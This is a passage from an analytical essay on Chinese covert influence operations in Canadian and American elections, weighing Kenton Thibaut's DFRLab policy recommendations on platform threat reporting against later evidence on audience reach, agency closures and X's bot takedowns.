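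Canadian officials were cautious too. Lethbridge News Now's *Beijing may have tried to discourage Canadians from voting Conservative* (2022) reports that a federal unit found what might be a Chinese Communist Party operation. WeChat news accounts in Canada falsely said the Conservatives would ban the app, according to records released by the Foreign Interference Commission, a public inquiry. But an official scan in the same records found that no Chinese-Canadian WeChat accounts had shared a *Global Times* article of 9 September criticising the Conservatives, so Beijing's control over the false stories remains unproven.

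Evidence of reach was better by the 2025 election. The Government of Canada's *Information operation on WeChat targeting the 45th General Election* (2025) describes articles about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, from an account called Youli-Youmian. The articles drew more engagement than posts by the *People's Daily*, which average about 30,000 interactions, and bot-like accounts reposted them within minutes of one another. This is an exception to the pattern of tiny audiences. Still, most WeChat users live in China, so the interaction counts don't show how many Canadian voters read the articles, and Carney's party won.

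### American elections

Thibaut thinks elections matter because online political debate is most intense during them. But she doesn't think Beijing's operations depend on who wins, and she expected them to continue after the 2024 vote. She thinks they aim to wear down Americans' trust in democracy over many years. In her view, China had no preferred presidential candidate that year because it saw both as hostile, and she quoted a commentator who compared them to two bowls of poison.

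China-linked accounts attacked critics of China in Congress, including Representatives Barry Moore and Michael McCaul and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Marco Rubio. Rubio wasn't on the ballot that year, and the other three won. The choice of targets suggests the aim was more to punish critics than to change the balance of Congress.

Thibaut expected AI to play a growing part in Chinese influence operations. She wrote that the party sees it as a way to tailor messages and to put out as much content as possible. Chinese operators were already using it to write headlines, choose keywords and reword plagiarised articles so that they ranked higher in search results. She forecast that China would keep trying to build AI into its operations, but this forecast does not cover whether the operations would work.

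American intelligence agencies later found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026), which cites anonymous sources familiar with the classified assessment. The agencies did conclude that Beijing had targeted specific races, as Thibaut had said.

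In July 2026, before the midterms, President Trump alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 election, but he offered no evidence of any disruption, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). Thibaut had cited an intelligence assessment that Beijing considered interfering in 2020 but decided the consequences of exposure would be too great.

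Four days before the midterms, Graphika reported that Spamouflage accounts were again posing as American voters on X and questioning the integrity of elections. One account had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a Philippine culture blog. Graphika couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked it or its owner had sold it. Linvill saw "no chance" that the network would sway any real political debate, and the Chinese embassy denied interfering. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites US intelligence sources who said Russia had been the most aggressive.

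Shortly before the vote, Cook wrote in *How China Might Target US Midterms* (2026) that no research showed Chinese propaganda playing a pivotal role. Like Thibaut, she thought Beijing's likely targets were individual critics in Congress. She worried more about influence that researchers can't easily see, including on WeChat, which has an estimated 1.5 million American users, and through Chinese AI models that American developers build into their products. About a fifth of Americans planned to use AI tools to learn about candidates or decide how to vote. But when researchers asked seven models 20 polling-style questions, the two Chinese models' answers didn't differ sharply from those of the five American ones.

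### Could AI make covert campaigns persuasive?

Thibaut's brief cites February 2024 testimony by Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND, who gave a stronger warning than she does. He argued that generative AI could greatly improve the Chinese military's influence operations by producing large amounts of convincing foreign-language content at low cost. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that fears about AI and elections were overstated, because extra content still has to compete for limited attention and political views are hard to change.

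They disagree mainly about what limits these campaigns. AI should help a great deal if the problem is bad writing, but much less if it is the lack of an audience, and the figures from X support the second explanation. Thibaut shares RAND's view of Chinese intentions but is closer to Simon and Altay on what the fake accounts have achieved. Simon and Altay's argument is about mass electorates, though, so it has little bearing on her points about officials and intimidated emigrants.

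## What governments and platforms should do

Most of Thibaut's advice to governments and platforms is in the issue brief she published on 30 July 2024. For the brief, DFRLab consulted experts through individual interviews, workshops and a virtual roundtable. The experts had studied or worked on authoritarian influence, Chinese foreign policy or the US government's handling of both. The first two parts of the brief combine their views without attributing them to individuals, and the third gives recommendations.

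Thibaut argues that Washington focuses too much on information manipulation and too little on keeping the information environment open, secure and interoperable, so that networks in different countries can work together. She thinks officials who treat Chinese influence as a messaging problem will always be reacting to Beijing. For example, Chinese diplomats tell developing countries that they lag in internet access because the West dominates technology. An American rebuttal would not improve those countries' access. She wants the United States and its allies to invest in connectivity and link that investment to their position in the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact.

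### Reports, data and warnings

Her most specific proposals concern covert campaigns, and several need an act of Congress. One proposed law would require platform companies, as a condition of operating, to publish quarterly threat reports detailing covert state activity on their services. In 2024 Meta and Microsoft issued such reports routinely, but other companies did so irregularly or had stopped. Voluntary reports could be informative. In May 2024, for example, TikTok said it had removed 16 China-based accounts with 110,000 followers between them, according to The Boston Globe (2024).

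Another law would require platforms and communications companies to tell the government when foreign actors target them. Companies now decide for themselves whether to report this, so officials get an incomplete picture of how an operation changes over the years. Thibaut doesn't name the agency that would receive the disclosures or say how sure a company must be that an actor is foreign.

Thibaut also recommends that Congress set standards for independent researchers' access to social media data, and asks platforms to restore access voluntarily. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, and X raised the price of its application programming interface, which outside software uses to collect posts, to more than most research organisations can afford. Thibaut also asks platforms to stop cutting their trust and safety teams, the staff who find and remove fake networks.

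Outside researchers need the data because no single company sees a whole campaign. Platforms hold the login records, but researchers can compare activity across platforms, as DiResta explains. From 2019 to 2024, her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. In one, the team found that dozens of accounts Meta had identified, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X.

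Thibaut also wants the executive branch's intelligence and security agencies to disclose foreign manipulation quickly when it threatens public understanding of a fast-moving event, with declassification standards that make this possible. Her model is early 2022, when American officials released intelligence about the false pretexts Russia was preparing for its invasion of Ukraine. The invasion went ahead, but she credits the disclosures with weakening the pretexts. Officials had warning of the invasion, though, and would have had much less to declassify about something like the WeChat essay on Kenny Chiu.

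In the United States, the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI already worked together to warn the public about foreign threats to elections. Thibaut proposes extending this cooperation to foreign influence outside election periods, which fits her view that Chinese operations continue whoever wins. She also proposes that, during election seasons, intelligence agencies flag unfinished assessments that might require urgent action. A joint report on lessons from past elections would help agencies plan for less predictable events.

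Thibaut's other recommendations are broader. She wants one information strategy that the State Department, the Pentagon and the trade agencies all refer to in their own plans. She also wants closer coordination with European, British, Canadian and Japanese officials, more research on Chinese aims, and more money for civil society groups abroad. She recommends pooling budgets, as in an existing fund for countering Chinese influence, for which the Biden administration requested $400 million in fiscal 2025. She mainly wanted extra money to go to USAID, the foreign aid agency, which had far more demand for such funds than it could meet. But the experts she consulted warned that many civil society groups hesitate to take money from the Defense Department. An account that the Pentagon shared with USAID could therefore deter the groups it was meant to help.

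### Do the proposals cover generative AI?

None of the recommendations is specific to generative AI. Thibaut notes only that policymakers are worried about it and that researchers are developing ways to detect it. Platforms would still have to report a covert state network that used AI-generated cartoons, because her reporting rules depend on who runs an account and whether they hide their role.

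Some AI-assisted campaigns could still escape the rules. Some operators work for contractors, as those behind the data-centre posts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) probably did. A platform might see that such accounts log in from China without knowing who is paying, so it could leave them out even if it had a duty to report "covert state actor activity". The rules would also not cover the AI-made parody about Venezuela, which CCTV published openly, but only the fake accounts that spread it on X. That seems right, because viewers of the original could tell who had made it.

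The larger omission is that Thibaut's reporting duties apply to platforms and communications companies but not to AI developers. X could see only what the accounts did on X, whereas OpenAI had the operators' prompts and published its findings voluntarily. A law in the spirit of Thibaut's proposals would require developers to report covert campaigns and pass identifying details to the platforms. It would also raise a privacy problem that her rules for platforms mostly avoid, because prompts are private and most posts are public. It would not affect Chinese operators who run Chinese models on their own machines.

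### Why she defends barriers between agencies

Thibaut wants the United States to connect its technology policy, regulation and diplomacy, but she rejects China's whole-of-government approach as a model because it serves the party's aim of controlling information. American law separates agencies' responsibilities partly to keep the government out of domestic debate, which the Constitution protects.

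The same division of labour slows the government down. In the brief's account, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence identifies operations such as Spamouflage, the State Department's Global Engagement Center helps establish who is behind them, and the Defense Department helps disrupt them. Thibaut says this division hinders a coherent strategy but is also "intentional and appropriate". She recommends removing barriers that are merely bureaucratic and keeping those the law requires.

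The distinction is easy to apply to a UN negotiation, where trade officials and diplomats can agree on a position without monitoring any American's speech, but much harder to apply when Americans share foreign material. When Alex Jones shared a Spamouflage account's post, for example, it became an American's political speech as well as part of a foreign operation. Thibaut offers no test for such cases.

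### Free speech, pressure and cost

Critics of this kind of work fear that officials will cite foreign interference to get lawful speech removed. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, released documents that she said proved the Global Engagement Center had taken part in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The alleged proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, to which DFRLab also contributed.

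DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replied that the Center had sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth raising with a platform. None included a removal request, and the platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent. DiResta is defending her own work, but she linked to the full documents. Her figures rebut the charge that the Center ordered removals, but they don't fully resolve the worry about pressure, since a company may treat a tip that began in the State Department differently from one sent by an ordinary user.

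Thibaut responds to such worries by saying that there are limits to what the government can and should do in monitoring information. For that reason, she gives universities, companies and civic groups a large role, and her legislative proposals require disclosure, not removal. Public reports would make it easier to see what platforms were doing. Confidential disclosures to agencies are more open to abuse, because they create a regular channel between officials and the companies they may want to influence. She proposes no limit on what officials could ask for in return. Publishing every government request about a post or account would be a simple safeguard. She also does not discuss whether a law compelling companies to publish threat reports would survive a free-speech challenge.

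Thibaut concedes that it is hard to know how much to spend, because it is hard to show value per dollar or success in stopping China from gaining ground in other countries. She partly answers this by arguing that a long-term strategy would spare the government from responding to every Chinese move. She adds that exchanges and scholarships are cheap compared with other programmes, though their effects are hard to measure.

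Thibaut doubts that online networks with minimal reach deserve so much of the government's effort, yet her most detailed legislative proposals are about finding and reporting them. The two positions are consistent if the reports include audience figures, which would help officials decide which networks to ignore. She asks for "details" of covert activity but doesn't specify audience figures.

### Digital upgrading in Japan

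Thibaut returned to these ideas with Dylan Plung, a Japan specialist at the National Bureau of Asian Research, in DFRLab's *Japan’s technology paradox* (2025). They again call for quarterly public reports and compulsory disclosure to governments, now as standards that Japan and other democracies would agree on. They also want those governments to compare what they learn about Chinese operations.

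Japan promotes digital governance abroad but has been slow to modernise its own administration. Only 7.5 percent of administrative procedures were available online in 2020, and 95 percent of businesses still used fax machines. Plung and Thibaut argue that this leaves the country more exposed to disinformation. They recommend faster modernisation, joint cybersecurity work and digital literacy programmes that draw on Taiwan's experience.

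Public support is not the obstacle, since 89 percent of respondents in a May 2024 survey by the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* wanted more regulation to combat AI-generated disinformation. The link between fax machines and disinformation is less clear. A ministry with poor systems may be slow to coordinate a reply, but better systems wouldn't stop people from seeing a false post. Paperless government would have made little difference to one of the article's examples, a group of nearly 200 fake accounts that promoted independence for Okinawa, mostly in Chinese. The figures for online procedures and faxes also predate the Digital Agency, which Japan set up in 2021 to fix the problem.

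Plung and Thibaut call for "whole-of-government actions" in Japan, the phrase Thibaut used in 2024 for the Chinese model she rejected. This doesn't really contradict her earlier position, because they mean modernising ministries and responding faster, not controlling debate. But the phrase is too broad to show which powers a democracy should combine.

### Washington closes its offices

The US government has since dismantled much of what Thibaut wanted to build on. The Global Engagement Center lost its funding in December 2024, and its successor, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference hub, closed in April 2025, according to Oxford Analytica. The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, ordered the Foreign Malign Influence Center to be scaled down and merged into other parts of the intelligence community. The Trump administration also shut down USAID. The Stanford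 Internet Observatory also closed, which DiResta blames on political pressure.

Thibaut had said that Washington concentrated too much on manipulation, but she wanted these offices to be part of a broader strategy, not closed. Their work is still needed. Five days after Rogers released the documents, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers to analyse foreign propaganda and map bot networks in support of Rogers's organisation.

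### X's takedowns and the state of reporting

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. It published screenshots but named no accounts, and it did not say what the rest had been doing. At least two of the images had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026).

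*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill, the Clemson researcher, checked the claim using the university's archive of suspended X accounts. He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement, and X had suspended each account after two or three posts. Far more people heard about the campaign from X's announcement, which drew 3.2 million views, than saw the campaign itself.

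Under a quarterly reporting law, X might have disclosed the posts in the spring, if it had recognised by then what they were. But the missing audience figures were a bigger problem than the timing. TikTok's 16 accounts in 2024 had 110,000 followers, while X's much larger network apparently reached almost nobody, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of the size of the threat. DiResta thought X was right to remove the network, but worried that politicians would use the larger number to dismiss Americans' genuine objections to data centres.

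In October, X suspended more than 13,000 accounts connected to suspected Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations, according to an Al Jazeera report carried by Dominican Republic Post as *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026). El Imparcial's *X suspende más de 13 mil cuentas vinculadas a presuntas operaciones* (2026) points out that X didn't say how many were linked to each country, so this disclosure was no more useful than X's previous one for judging China's part.

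Google reports more regularly. *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists 147 YouTube channels that Google removed in January while investigating operations linked to China, and the company published another bulletin for the second quarter (2026). A typical entry gives the number of channels, the language and the theme. The bulletins meet Thibaut's demand for regular reports, but they give outsiders little information for checking Google's conclusions.

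Independent researchers still find networks that platforms have missed or not disclosed. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes more than 330 previously unreported fake accounts, probably connected to China. ASPI's *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026) describes how Clemson researchers identified 130 accounts that posed as ordinary people in Australia, the United States and the Philippines and appeared to use AI-written text. X suspended them only after the Australian news site Crikey asked about them.

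Researchers have also found ways to work with less data. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill's colleague Patrick Warren explains how they measured the spread of 11 false Russian stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They mostly counted posts on X that combined his name with a telltale word, such as "yacht", and collected the full text of only a sample. In the week after it appeared, each story made up an average of about 8 percent of the conversation about him. The method works because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and yachts together before. Linvill's search for the data-centre posts also depended on an unusual hashtag. A covert account that complains about electricity bills in the same words as everyone else would be much harder to find this way.
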